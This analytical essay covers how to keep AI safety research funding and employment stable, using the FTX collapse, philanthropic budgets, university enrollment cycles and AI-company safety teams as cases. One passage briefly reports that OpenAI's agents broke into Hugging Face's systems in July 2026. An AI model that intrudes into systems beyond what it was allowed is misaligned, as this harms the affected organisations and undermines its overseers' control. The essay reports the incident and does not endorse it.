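AI safety's own funding bust was much faster. The FTX Future Fund, a charity that relied on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

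In November 2022 customers of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

Some organizations lost money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's bankruptcy managers also investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

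Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also offered quick grants. But Open Philanthropy had less to give than a year earlier, because most of its money came from an early stake in Facebook, whose parent company lost almost two-thirds of its market value in 2022. Open Philanthropy became more selective about new grants in this area just as more people needed them.

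Nobody seems to have counted how many people left jobs or started organizations because of the Future Fund's promises, or how many of them later left AI safety. Those who had made these changes before the collapse then had to compete for much less money.

The Future Fund's grantees had days to adjust, compared with years for the NIH's. A gradual spending plan would not have protected the Future Fund's grantees, because their promised money depended on FTX, which failed. They would have been safe only if the fund had obtained the money honestly and moved it out of FTX before the collapse.

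### Who controls the money in late 2026

Public data suggest that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than 70 percent of the roughly $550 million from the largest philanthropic funders. The data count some grants twice because they pass through two funders.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is probably falling. The advisory group Longview Philanthropy is on course to direct about $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend about $250 million on making society more resilient to AI, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. One projection puts Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending on AI safety at $1 billion, but that looks too high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give $2 billion in total, with about half going to global health charities,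 according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half has to cover AI safety and about a dozen other causes.

By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient and the work of many Republican-leaning think tanks. It may have been right each time, but groups that got most of their budget from it had few other funders to turn to. Coefficient Giving has asked for more independent donors. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own least valuable AI safety grants, because they include work it is badly placed to fund.

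New donors need someone to evaluate grants. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this seriously for AI safety. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving judged that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same, though it is not an impartial judge of its own grants. If that is right, it had been missing good projects because it had too few staff.

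In late 2025 the team had three grant investigators and made about $47 million in grants per investigator. At that rate, 30 to 60 people could direct $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The expected wealth from AI companies could easily exceed that.

### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many employees have also made pledges. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent a tenth of it each year, they would give $37 billion. Berger's projection of roughly $40 billion a year, reported by TNW, is essentially the same estimate and assumes that both companies go public.

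Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even 1 percent would be $370 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving spent on the field in 2025. Ten percent would be $3.7 billion a year, more than current grantmakers could direct.

The money has not fully arrived. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic was still amending the registration statement that a company files before its shares begin trading. Staff can sell some shares without a listing, through private sales that the company arranges. There appears to be no public total of their donations so far, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but lets them wait years before choosing a charity. An organization that relies on these pledges to hire is taking some of the same risk that the Future Fund's grantees took, even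 if nobody has acted dishonestly.

AI shares are a particularly risky way to pay for AI safety. A fall in their price would reduce donors' wealth and, at the same time, probably lead AI companies to cut jobs, including safety jobs. Suppose a field has 400 researchers at AI companies and 600 at nonprofits, and donors with AI shares pay for half of the nonprofit jobs. Share prices then halve, the companies cut a quarter of their safety staff, and the donors cut their grants in half. The field loses 100 company jobs and 150 nonprofit jobs at once, so the people leaving the companies can't move to the nonprofits.

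If the donors had sold their shares earlier and put the money into safer assets, the nonprofits could have kept their 150 people and perhaps hired some of the other 100. Any new hiring would also have been well timed, because when companies stop bidding for researchers, more of each dollar goes toward employing people and less toward raising their pay.

Funding from people who own Anthropic shares also raises doubts about researchers' independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood depends on philanthropy and had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune. If the next such grant comes from Anthropic shareholders, Redwood could be investigating its donors' company or that company's main rival.

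Researchers may avoid conclusions they expect a donor to dislike, even if the donor never interferes. Former AI company staff may also prefer technical projects to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development, because they believe in the work they used to do. Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for safeguards because governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. That is a good reason for outside funding, but it is weaker when the outside funders' wealth depends on the companies' success.

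Selling the shares before making grants would reduce both the financial risk and the conflict of interest. Donors may still have friends at a former employer or feel loyal to it, so organizations that investigate AI companies should also limit how much of their budget comes from people connected to any one company. Donors who sell early may miss further gains, and some will reasonably think that a larger fortune later is worth the risk. The argument for holding shares is strongest for money they don't expect to spend for many years.

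### Ways to make funding last

Funders have several tools for protecting research jobs, and they suit different dangers:

| Tool | Most useful for | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-year grants | Letting employers offer jobs of two or three years | The funder can't easily redirect the money |
| Reserves held by each organization | Surviving a late or cancelled grant | Cash sits unused in good years |
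| Endowments | Paying for a few posts indefinitely | They need a very large sum at the start |
| Bridge funds | Supporting good researchers between grants | Someone has to choose quickly who gets the money |
| Money for mentors' time | Turning juniors into research leads | It does little in a slump if the juniors' own jobs disappear |

A multi-year grant protects its recipient only if the money is safe. A funder can promise $500,000 a year for four years or pay $2 million at the start. Paying at the start is safer for the recipient, but if the funder's budget is fixed, it can leave too little money for others.

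Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and makes 50 new four-year grants annually, each worth $500,000 a year. It then starts paying every new grant in full at the start. In the first year it still owes $75 million on older grants, so it can afford only about 12 new ones. It can make 25 in the second year, 37 in the third and 50 again from the fourth. People who apply during the first three years therefore have a much worse chance of getting a grant.

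The NIH has recently run into this problem. ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026), a leaflet from a group that campaigns for NIH funding, makes the same comparison between $500,000 a year and $2 million at once. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won R01 grants fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. Among researchers within ten years of their degree, the success rate fell from 26 to 19 percent, partly because more of them applied. New awards fell even though total spending on research project grants rose 3 percent, and NIH (2026) thinks this was probably partly because it paid more grants in advance. By June 2026, new competitive awards had recovered somewhat but were still 22 percent below the same point in 2024, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY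 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)*.

AI safety funders can avoid this squeeze by paying in advance while their budgets are growing. A donor who has just sold shares could fund three years of a research lead's salary without cancelling anyone else's grant. The recipient should keep the money in a bank account or short-term government bonds.

Endowments are harder to justify. At a 4 percent payout, an endowment needs $62.5 million to employ ten researchers at $250,000 each per year. Spent now, the same money would pay for 250 researcher-years. An endowment makes sense for a few posts that will be useful for decades, such as professorships, but is a poor choice for a funder who expects AI systems to do most research within ten years.

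A bridge fund needs much less money. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small payment to each research grant, which universities would save to support researchers when spending levels off. If AI safety funders set aside another 5 percent on top of $400 million in yearly grants, they would have $60 million after three years. At $250,000 per person per year, this could employ 480 people for six months, long enough for many of them to find another grant or related work. The fund should be separate from the largest donor, since a fund that depends on the same fortune could disappear when people need it.

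Bridge money should go first to research leads, who are the slowest to replace, and to the juniors they supervise.

### A rule for smoothing

A foundation can also protect its grantees by changing its budget more slowly than its assets change. Some university endowments do this by basing each year's spending partly on the previous year's.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in its first year. Its shares then soar to $10 billion, fall to $5 billion in the third year and stay there. If it always spends 10 percent of its assets, its budget swings with the share price. A smoother rule gives last year's budget a weight of 70 percent and the 10 percent target a weight of 30 percent:

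budget(t) = 0.7 × budget(t−1) + 0.3 × 10% of assets(t)

In the second year, this gives 0.7 × $100 million + 0.3 × $1 billion, or $370 million. In the table, both rules start at $100 million, and the effect of the grants on the foundation's assets is left out.

| Year | Assets | Budget at 10% of assets | Smoothed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $370 million |
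| 3 | $5 billion | $500 million | $409 million |
| 4 | $5 billion | $500 million | $436 million |

If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, the 10 percent rule pays for 400 people in the first year, 4,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. Half of the researchers lose their funding in the third year, although the foundation is still five times as rich as when it started. The smoothed budget pays for 400, then 1,480, then about 1,640, so nobody has to leave when the foundation's wealth falls.

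Smoothing is risky if the foundation keeps the unspent money in the same shares. In the second year it spends $630 million less than it would under the 10 percent rule, and that money would lose half its value when the price falls. If the shares become worthless, as FTX's did, the formula will still produce a budget of $259 million in the third year, but the foundation can pay for it only with money it has already moved elsewhere. It should therefore sell enough shares each year to cover several years of planned grants.

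The weight on last year's budget is a judgment call. At 70 percent, the foundation closes about half the gap between its budget and its target in two years. A lower weight lets it respond faster to a real opportunity but passes on more of the swings in the share price. The foundation could also set a lower weight for computing than for salaries, since cutting a computing budget doesn't end anyone's career.

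Donors who expect a large influx of money can smooth funding by giving more before it arrives. If an organization will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would increase its funding by 10 percent this year but only 1 percent next year. The early money could pay for the managers and supervisors the organization will need to use the later money well.

### When spending fast is better

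The smoothed budget spends $879 million over the first three years, while the 10 percent rule spends $1.6 billion. If those three years decide whether powerful AI systems are safe, holding back $721 million to keep careers stable could be a terrible mistake, because a foundation could still have billions when its money can no longer change anything.

The more money a rush wastes, the more the early years must matter to justify it. Suppose a funder has $1.1 billion for salaries over two years. It can spend $1 billion in the first year and $100 million in the second, or $550 million in each. Assume the elasticity of researcher supply is 0.5, and let one unit be the number of researchers that $100 million can hire in a year. With the rush, the funder employs about 2.15 units in the first year and 1 in the second. With the even plan, it employs about 1.77 in each year, or 12 percent more in total.

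The rush is still better if work in the second year is worth less than about half as much as work in the first. With an elasticity of 2, the threshold rises to about 72 percent, because the first year's money buys more people and less extra pay. A budget between the two plans may be better than either. But the comparison suggests that spending nearly everything at once on salaries makes sense only if the funder believes the value of research is falling very quickly.

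Other expenses are easier to increase quickly. Romer points out that if suppliers can readily provide more equipment, a government that wants more should pay for it directly instead of subsidizing all research. AI safety organizations can buy computing within days, if suppliers have enough, and can hire consulting engineers for a few months. They can also offer prizes for well-defined results, although prizes mainly suit people who can afford to work before they get paid. None of this requires newcomers to start a long training program that the funder may not support to the end.

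A funder that thinks the next three years matter most should therefore spend heavily on computing, short contracts and experienced people who can start immediately. It can add permanent jobs and training places more slowly, paying for each one up front. If it is wrong about the timing, it will have overspent on computing, but the research leads will still have jobs.

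## How can universities expand without being stranded when demand falls?

A professor who gets a permanent post at 35 may hold it for 30 years, and a new building can last even longer, but a wave of student interest can end within ten years. Computer science departments, where many academic AI safety researchers work, have just been through such a wave. Those that made too many long-term commitments during the boom will find it harder to pay for anything new, including AI safety.

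### Campuses after the boom

MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes Neumont, a for-profit college in Salt Lake City with about 500 students. The college renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017, then returned to the name Neumont University in 2025. One student who started in 2023 recalled that about half of her class left within three terms. She graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while looking for a web developer job.

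Larger and richer institutions had the same trouble with timing. Dartmouth College began planning a $200 million building project for computer science in 2018, but the building didn't open until 2022, a year after the number of majors peaked at 263. By 2026 the number had fallen to 212. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below. MarketWatch reports that computer science enrollment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025.

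If a department needs one teacher for every 30 students, Tennessee would have needed about 10 teachers in 2015, 22 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. If all 22 had permanent posts and stayed for 30 years, about 0.7 of them would retire each year, so the department would take four or five years to shrink to 19. In practice it would take longer, because people hired during a boom are mostly young.

The department could instead hire only as many permanent teachers as it would need in a bad year. If it expects 450 students in such a year, it needs 15 permanent teachers, and at the peak it adds seven people on three-year contracts. With two or three contracts ending each year, it could go from 22 teachers to 19 in under two years without dismissing anyone early. But this moves the risk from the university to the people on contracts, who may have to leave just as other departments stop hiring.

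Some departments now have more instructors than they need, according to faculty members who spoke to MarketWatch, but that doesn't mean they have too many professors. The National Academies found that between 2006 and 2015, tenure-track computer science faculty at research universities grew only about a tenth as fast as majors. In large departments, the average number of majors rose from 341 to 970. At those rates, a department that started with 341 majors and 25 professors would have gone from about 14 majors per professor to 33. Even if enrollment then fell by half, the ratio would still be higher than in 2006.

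Fewer students can also mean better teaching. In 2024 nearly 1,200 students took one core course at the University of Michigan, and a teaching assistant told MarketWatch that each student could get only five minutes of help while a hundred others waited. At Williams College, the head of computer science welcomed the decline because the department no longer has to turn so many students away from introductory courses. If a department cut staff in proportion to enrollment, it would lose this benefit and the spare time its staff could use to teach something new.

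### How departments coped with earlier surges

US computer science departments first ran out of room in the early 1980s. Roberts (2016), in *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science*, argues that the number of degrees fell afterward because universities turned students away, but fell after 2004 because students lost interest.

Roberts, who headed the computer science department at Wellesley College at the time, describes the teacher shortage in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* In 1979 American and Canadian universities produced 248 computer science PhDs. Fewer than 100 of them chose academic careers, while more than 650 academic jobs were open. A 1982 report by Kent Curtis of the National Science Foundation found that 80 percent of universities were raising teaching loads, half were offering fewer but larger courses, and two-thirds were relying more on graduate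 assistants or part-time staff. These measures made academic jobs less attractive, which worsened the shortage.

Universities also retrained professors from other subjects. Nearly 400 studied computing in the summer of 1984, in programmes that lasted from two weeks to three years part-time. Roberts thinks computing could not have survived as a subject without them.

Eventually, many departments capped enrollment. Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its electrical engineering and computer science major. Wellesley also set a minimum grade, but this did little to help the staff, because students became more competitive and often angry. Roberts left for a research laboratory.

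The technology job market was fairly healthy in the mid-1980s, which fits Roberts's explanation. But the explanation rests partly on one person's memory, and the National Academies describe the evidence that caps caused past declines as anecdotal.

The number of computer science graduates can be a misleading measure of students' interest in computing. Berkeley expects about 350 in 2027, down from 1,029 in 2025, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Kashkooli, a student journalist, reports that the department's chair, Jelani Nelson, attributes the fall to the high cost of instruction. Berkeley began admitting fewer intended computer science majors in fall 2022. Yet total enrollment in its three main computing and data majors grew by nearly a thousand between 2020 and 2025, according to *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip*.

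### Whom the caps exclude

*College Major Restrictions and Student Stratification* (Bleemer and Mehta, 2024) examines 25 grade requirements that four University of California campuses introduced for popular majors, using data on about 500,000 students who enrolled between 1975 and 2018. It compares how each major changed after its restriction began with how other majors changed over the same period.

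The share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in a newly restricted major fell by 20 percent on average. The students who lost access tended to have had fewer academic opportunities before college. Bleemer and Mehta also predicted each student's intended major from their first-term courses. They found that Black, Hispanic and Native American students who had intended to enter a restricted major tended to end up in less lucrative ones.

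Bleemer and Mehta found that caps did not measurably improve how well students matched their majors, how much the restricted majors raised earnings, or how far the excluded students got in their education. This weakens one argument a university might make for a cap, that it directs students to subjects that suit them better. The results cover many majors at four campuses in one state, so the effect in any particular computer science department could differ. They also provide little evidence on whether a cap keeps overworked professors from leaving, which may be the best argument for one.

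Caps could hurt AI safety in particular because the field recruits from mathematics, physics and policy as well as computer science. A physics student who can't get into a machine-learning course because majors have filled it may never find out that safety research is an option.

The National Academies discuss several alternatives, each with drawbacks. Larger classes let everyone in but leave less time for each student. Teaching-only posts add capacity faster than research posts but can create two tiers of faculty. Training PhDs from other subjects to teach computing gives a university more flexibility if demand later falls, but it takes time from the computer scientists who train them. The National Academies recommend that universities set a target for long-run faculty growth and avoid following booms and busts too closely.

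This is sensible advice, but the same report expected enrollment to stay high or keep growing "for many years to come", and that forecast held for about six years. Departments should therefore plan for a range of enrollments and make permanent hires for the lower end.

### Five ways to add AI safety

The options for adding AI safety to a university differ greatly in cost and in how hard they are to undo. The cost estimates assume that a teacher costs $160,000 a year and teaches four courses, or $40,000 per course, and that a researcher costs $250,000 a year. The time for a new degree comes from UC Santa Barbara, and the figures for a doctoral center come from the UK. The other times are rough estimates.

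| Option | Cost | Time until students start | How to close it | If safety jobs disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-week module in an existing course | About $8,000 a year | One term | Drop it the next term | Students have an ordinary computer science degree |
| Specialization with three new courses | About $120,000 a year | One to two years | Keep the courses as electives | Students have a computer science degree with some unusual courses |
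| Degree with six new courses | About $240,000 a year | Two years | Stop admissions and teach until the last students finish | Depends on how much general computing the degree includes |
| Research center with five researchers | About $1.25 million a year | About a year | Let the grant run out | Researchers need new grants or other jobs |
| Doctoral training center | About £10 million for around 60 students | About 18 months | Stop admissions and support the last students for four years | Depends on whether the research methods are useful elsewhere |

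Adding a module to an existing course is the cheapest way for a university to find out whether students are interested in AI safety. For example, a machine-learning course could spend three weeks on testing models for dangerous behavior, with new programming exercises replacing existing ones. Instructors with spare time could write the module now. It could show a few hundred students a year what the work involves, though it would not train them to be researchers.

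A specialization lets students study AI safety in more depth while still earning a widely understood degree. UC San Diego already offers computer science with a specialization in bioinformatics, and an AI safety version could work the same way.

### What an AI degree does and doesn't provide

Many universities have gone further and created new AI degrees. As of 2025, the United States had 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programmes in AI, according to eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows*.

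One of them is UC San Diego's AI major, which started in fall 2025 with more than 200 students. The university expects it to have 1,000 by 2029. The major includes two new introductory courses, a required ethics course and a final-year project (UC San Diego, 2025). The first introductory course covers how AI systems work and how their outputs can go wrong. That is useful background for safety research, but one ethics course doesn't teach students to evaluate dangerous capabilities or work out what is happening inside a model.

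Students in UC San Diego's AI degree can count eight units of independent study, the equivalent of two ordinary courses, toward their electives, according to *B.S. Artificial Intelligence (CSE-BS-004)* (2026). They can use those units for safety research, so the limit is the number of professors who can supervise a safety project.

The rules also protect students if AI becomes less popular. AI majors can switch to any of the department's other majors without restriction, although in 2026–27 nobody can switch into AI. The sample four-year plan is mostly programming, mathematics, systems and theory, so a student who switches loses little. If applications for AI fall, the same professors can teach computer science students, which protects the university too.

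San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science enrollment did not fall in 2025, and the only one with an AI major at the time, according to GovTech. About one in five applications to its computer science department over two years were for the AI major (TechSpot). The major may have attracted students, but one campus isn't enough to show that, and some of the applicants would probably have chosen computer science anyway.

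UC Santa Barbara's computer science professors proposed an AI major in fall 2024, and the university approved it in January 2026. About 20 students were due to start in fall 2026, with about 200 expected by 2029 (UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB computer science department to offer undergraduate major in AI* (2026)). The first four-year graduates will therefore finish in 2030, nearly six years after the proposal. The major needs only six new courses because it also uses existing ones, according to Daily Nexus' *College of Engineering to offer new AI major* (2026).

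Universities have little reason to create a separate AI safety degree. The field is small, its methods change quickly, and universities can offer the same courses sooner as a specialization within an existing degree. Separate degrees make more sense at the doctoral level, where students need several years of supervised research.

### Britain's doctoral centers

In the UK, a center for doctoral training admits a group of PhD students each year and teaches them together. In February 2019, King's College London announced a center in Safe and Trusted AI, run with Imperial College London, as part of a £100 million national programme (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). The center was still recruiting fully funded students for October 2023, according to Meroño Peñuela (2022).

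The center focused on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as rules and statements that people can read. Researchers can sometimes prove that such a system is safe (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, *PhD programme*). But the AI systems that cause the most concern today are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numbers. The center's first students were finishing their four-year doctorates soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

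The students' training can still be useful, because people who know how to verify software can check the code that AI systems write. The students also had internships and group projects with companies. But a center can commit itself to one approach for years, so its courses should cover several.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, held another competition in 2023. King's proposed a successor called STaR-AI, which was one of 32 shortlisted bids (UKRI, 2023) but not one of the 12 that shared £117 million that October (UKRI). King's now runs STaR-AI as a doctoral programme under its own name, with supervisors from computing, digital humanities and law (King's College London's *STaR-AI*). The work continued without the new grant, probably because the supervisors already had university posts.

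The University of York won funding for a center that plans to train 60 people to keep AI systems, such as those in cancer screening and self-driving cars, safe throughout their use. This work is further from the risks of very advanced AI than most AI safety research, but hospitals, carmakers and regulators could all employ the center's graduates, who therefore depend much less on AI safety donors.

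The 12 centers received an average of £9.75 million each. At 60 students per center, that is about £160,000 of public money per student, not counting contributions from companies and other partners. The first students were due to start in the 2024–25 academic year, about 18 months after the shortlisting, and most will finish in 2028 or later.

### Using the professors universities already have

Universities can also get safety research from professors in other subjects. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives mathematicians open problems in their own fields that require no experience in AI safety. One concerns two computer programs that can read each other's code, where each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mathematicians know that such programs can cooperate, but not how long the proofs need to be. A student could begin by writing two such programs and measuring when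 they start to cooperate.

Having mathematics professors take up AI safety research costs almost nothing to set up, and a professor who loses interest still has a job. It could also add supervisors, which the field needs more than it needs beginners. However, a professor new to the field may choose mathematically interesting questions that have little effect on real AI systems. Working with an experienced safety researcher on the first project would reduce that risk.

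### Faculty, computing power and access to models

Tenure protects professors from dismissal but doesn't stop them from leaving. In 2025, 90 percent of the departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey had lost at least one faculty member. That figure doesn't separate people who joined AI companies from those who retired or moved to another university. Companies are strong competitors, though, since by 2018 they were already attracting more than half of new computer science PhDs.

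In 1980 *Business Week* accused industry of eating its own seed corn by hiring both computer science professors and the students who would have replaced them. The Computing Research Association reported the same worry during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Academic computer science survived both times, but a small safety group is more fragile. If a department has two safety professors with five doctoral students each and one professor leaves, five students need a new supervisor, and the remaining professor may not have time for them. Part-time company posts could help by letting professors earn more without giving up their students.

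Computing power is another limit. A UK doctoral place receives £160,000 of public money, or a little over $200,000. OpenAI's median researcher, who used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, would spend that in about four months of working days. A university group can't match this for every student, so it has to choose projects that need less computing, such as theory, small experiments and the design of better tests.

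Even with more money, academics would have limited access to the most advanced models. To study a model's internal workings, researchers need its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and companies don't generally share the weights of these models. Academics can use models with public weights, but can't be sure that the results apply to stronger ones. Levine points out that safety researchers now rely heavily on reading the text in which models reason, while newer models can increasingly reason without producing text. As this becomes more common, researchers who can see only a model's text will miss more of what it does.

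Doctoral funding limits the field even where supervisors are available. US computer science departments are already admitting fewer doctoral students. British doctoral training centers rely heavily on outside partners. Businesses, charities and public bodies contributed £420 million, in cash or in kind, to a £1 billion round covering many sciences (UKRI's *£1 billion doctoral training investment announced*). If a fall in AI investment led companies to withdraw, some centers could lose funding just as their graduates' job prospects worsened.

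### Are universities the field's most stable home?

Universities are stable employers for people whose salaries come from teaching or general university budgets. A machine learning professor can study AI safety during a funding slump, or work on something else and return later. Few nonprofits could keep paying someone through several years without grants.

Specialized centers are much less secure, even within old universities. The King's center depended on winning a competition, but it lost the next one, and most of the 32 shortlisted bids got nothing. In April 2024, Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied the risks of advanced AI for almost two decades. The faculty that housed the institute had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising.

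There seems to be no study of how long safety researchers stay at universities compared with nonprofits or companies. The available cases suggest that a safety researcher's job is most secure in an ordinary department, in a post that would still be useful if interest in AI safety disappeared. However, the university can't make a tenured professor keep working on safety.

A donor could help create such posts without paying for them forever. In the example department of 22 permanent teachers, someone retires about every 16 months. The donor could pay a new machine-learning professor with a record in AI safety for five years, and the university would agree in advance to take over the salary when an older professor retired. At $250,000 a year, the donor would spend $1.25 million, about a fifth of the cost of an endowment for the same post. The department would get its next professor a few years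 early and end up with no more permanent staff than it started with. Departments expect to hire about 11.5 percent more assistant professors next year, so some could make such an agreement soon.

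## Can AI companies and regulators steady the demand for safety researchers?

A few AI companies employ between 14 and 42 percent of technical safety researchers, depending on the count. The lower figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counted 604 people, 85 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The higher figure replaces those 85 with the 373 people Olson counted at four companies in March 2026. The fourth company, xAI, adds almost nothing to the total because its safety team has only two or three people, according to Mentat. Olson probably defined safety work more broadly, so the true share is likely somewhere in between.

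The companies are still hiring safety staff, but most of their growth is in other jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Openings are a rough guide to hiring, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

### What each kind of employer pays

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at the salary below. The figure for METR comes from a job advertisement that Ottenheimer, a critic of the organization, quotes in *METR DFIR Role* (2026).

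| Employer | Job | Advertised yearly pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Technical staff, investigating computer intrusions | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, biological and chemical risks | $295,000 to $445,000, before shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist | Up to about £145,000 ($190,000) |

METR pays higher salaries than OpenAI but, unlike OpenAI, has no shares to give its staff. It still can't find enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times larger than the present 35 and says METR could raise the money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Most nonprofits pay much less than METR.

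Governments can't come close to matching what AI companies pay. The main pay scale for US federal staff ends just below $200,000, and new computer science professors usually earn well under that. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has said that the American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff (TNW). Pay is an obvious explanation, though nobody seems to have published the institutes' turnover or asked former staff why they left.

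### How company hiring can shrink everyone else

A hypothetical field has 300 safety researchers at companies and 700 elsewhere. The companies hire 200 more, of whom 80 are new to the field and 120 come from nonprofits, universities and government. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,080, even though the number outside the companies falls from 700 to 580.

The loss is worse if the companies take research leads. If 40 of the 120 were leads who each supervised two juniors, 80 juniors would need a new supervisor. The companies might train juniors themselves, but they can afford to hire trained researchers instead.

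Some of this movement into companies is useful. The people MATS interviewed said that turning safety research into working products can't be studied outside the leading companies. But a company's own staff can't check it independently, so hiring more safety researchers there doesn't make up for losing independent ones.

A hiring drive leads to more poaching when new people enter the field slowly. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) matched US patents from 1970 to 2019 with the stock market's reaction to them. When the average patent in a research field became 1 percent more valuable, only 0.14 percent more inventors applied for patents in that field. With an elasticity that low, a 50 percent rise in spending on researchers would raise their pay by about 43 percent and their number by only 5 percent.

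AI safety can probably attract people faster than this estimate suggests, since engineers can move into it within a year. Patent values are also an indirect measure of what inventors earn. The estimate is most relevant to experienced leads, who take a long time to train.

### Do companies hire researchers to keep them from rivals?

American companies spend more and more on research while productivity grows more slowly. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors attribute this to defensive hiring, in which an established company employs extra researchers partly to make them too expensive for newcomers.

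In their model, the established company moves first and sets the wage, and startups then decide whether to hire at that wage. A startup enters only if its chance of success is at least:

wage of a researcher ÷ profit from success

If success would bring a startup $10 million and a researcher costs $500,000, the startup needs at least a 5 percent chance of success to justify the hire. If the established company pushes pay up to $1 million, the startup needs a 10 percent chance, and the less promising startups give up.

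Higher pay benefits the established company by making it less likely to be replaced. Suppose the company earns $100 million from its current product, and higher pay cuts the chance of losing that profit from 10 to 8 percent. This raises its expected profit by $2 million. Paying 20 researchers $50,000 more each costs $1 million, so the policy is profitable even if the researchers discover nothing.

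A large employer also has an incentive to do the opposite and hire fewer people so that it can pay them less. Defensive hiring is the stronger incentive when innovations are small, startups are inefficient at research and entering the market is expensive. The market for advanced AI is expensive to enter, but recent advances have been large, so it is unclear from the theory which incentive is stronger for AI companies.

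The patent data broadly fit the model. In industries where established companies spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared and the established ones lasted longer, especially where researchers were scarce. These are correlations, and they hold only in the short run. Over time, high pay attracts more people into research, which weakens the strategy.

There is no direct evidence that AI companies hire safety researchers to corner the supply, and a company trying to do so would probably give them more than 3.4 percent of its jobs. But the field is so small that hiring a few hundred people can drain it, even if no one intends to. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was barring some AI researchers from joining rivals for 6 to 12 months after they left. That looks defensive, although such clauses also protect trade secrets.

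Safety researchers can also threaten a company by publishing embarrassing findings about its models. Hiring a critic removes that threat, whatever the company's motive. Outsiders could check whether researchers keep publishing unwelcome results after a company hires them.

### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has the largest safety staff on Olson's list and also the longest record of reorganizing it.

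| Team | Dates | What happened to the people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, joined Anthropic; the other, Ilya Sutskever, founded a new AI company; many of the rest moved to other OpenAI teams |
| AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | Closed October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, left and later founded a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing; others changed teams |
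| Mission Alignment, which explained and promoted the company's mission | September 2024 to February 2026 | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist"; the others changed teams |
| The separate safety group | Merged into research, July 2026 | Its head, Johannes Heidecke, left; the rest joined the research organization |

Most of these people seem to have stayed in AI, and several still work on safety, so the field lost fewer people than the headlines suggested. It lost more of the companies' commitment to particular work. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but former staff said in 2024 that the team never got it.

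Moving safety staff into research teams can help, because they can then influence a model while the company is still building it. But it also makes later cuts harder to see, since outsiders notice when a company dissolves a team of 25, but not when 25 people across five teams gradually take on other work.

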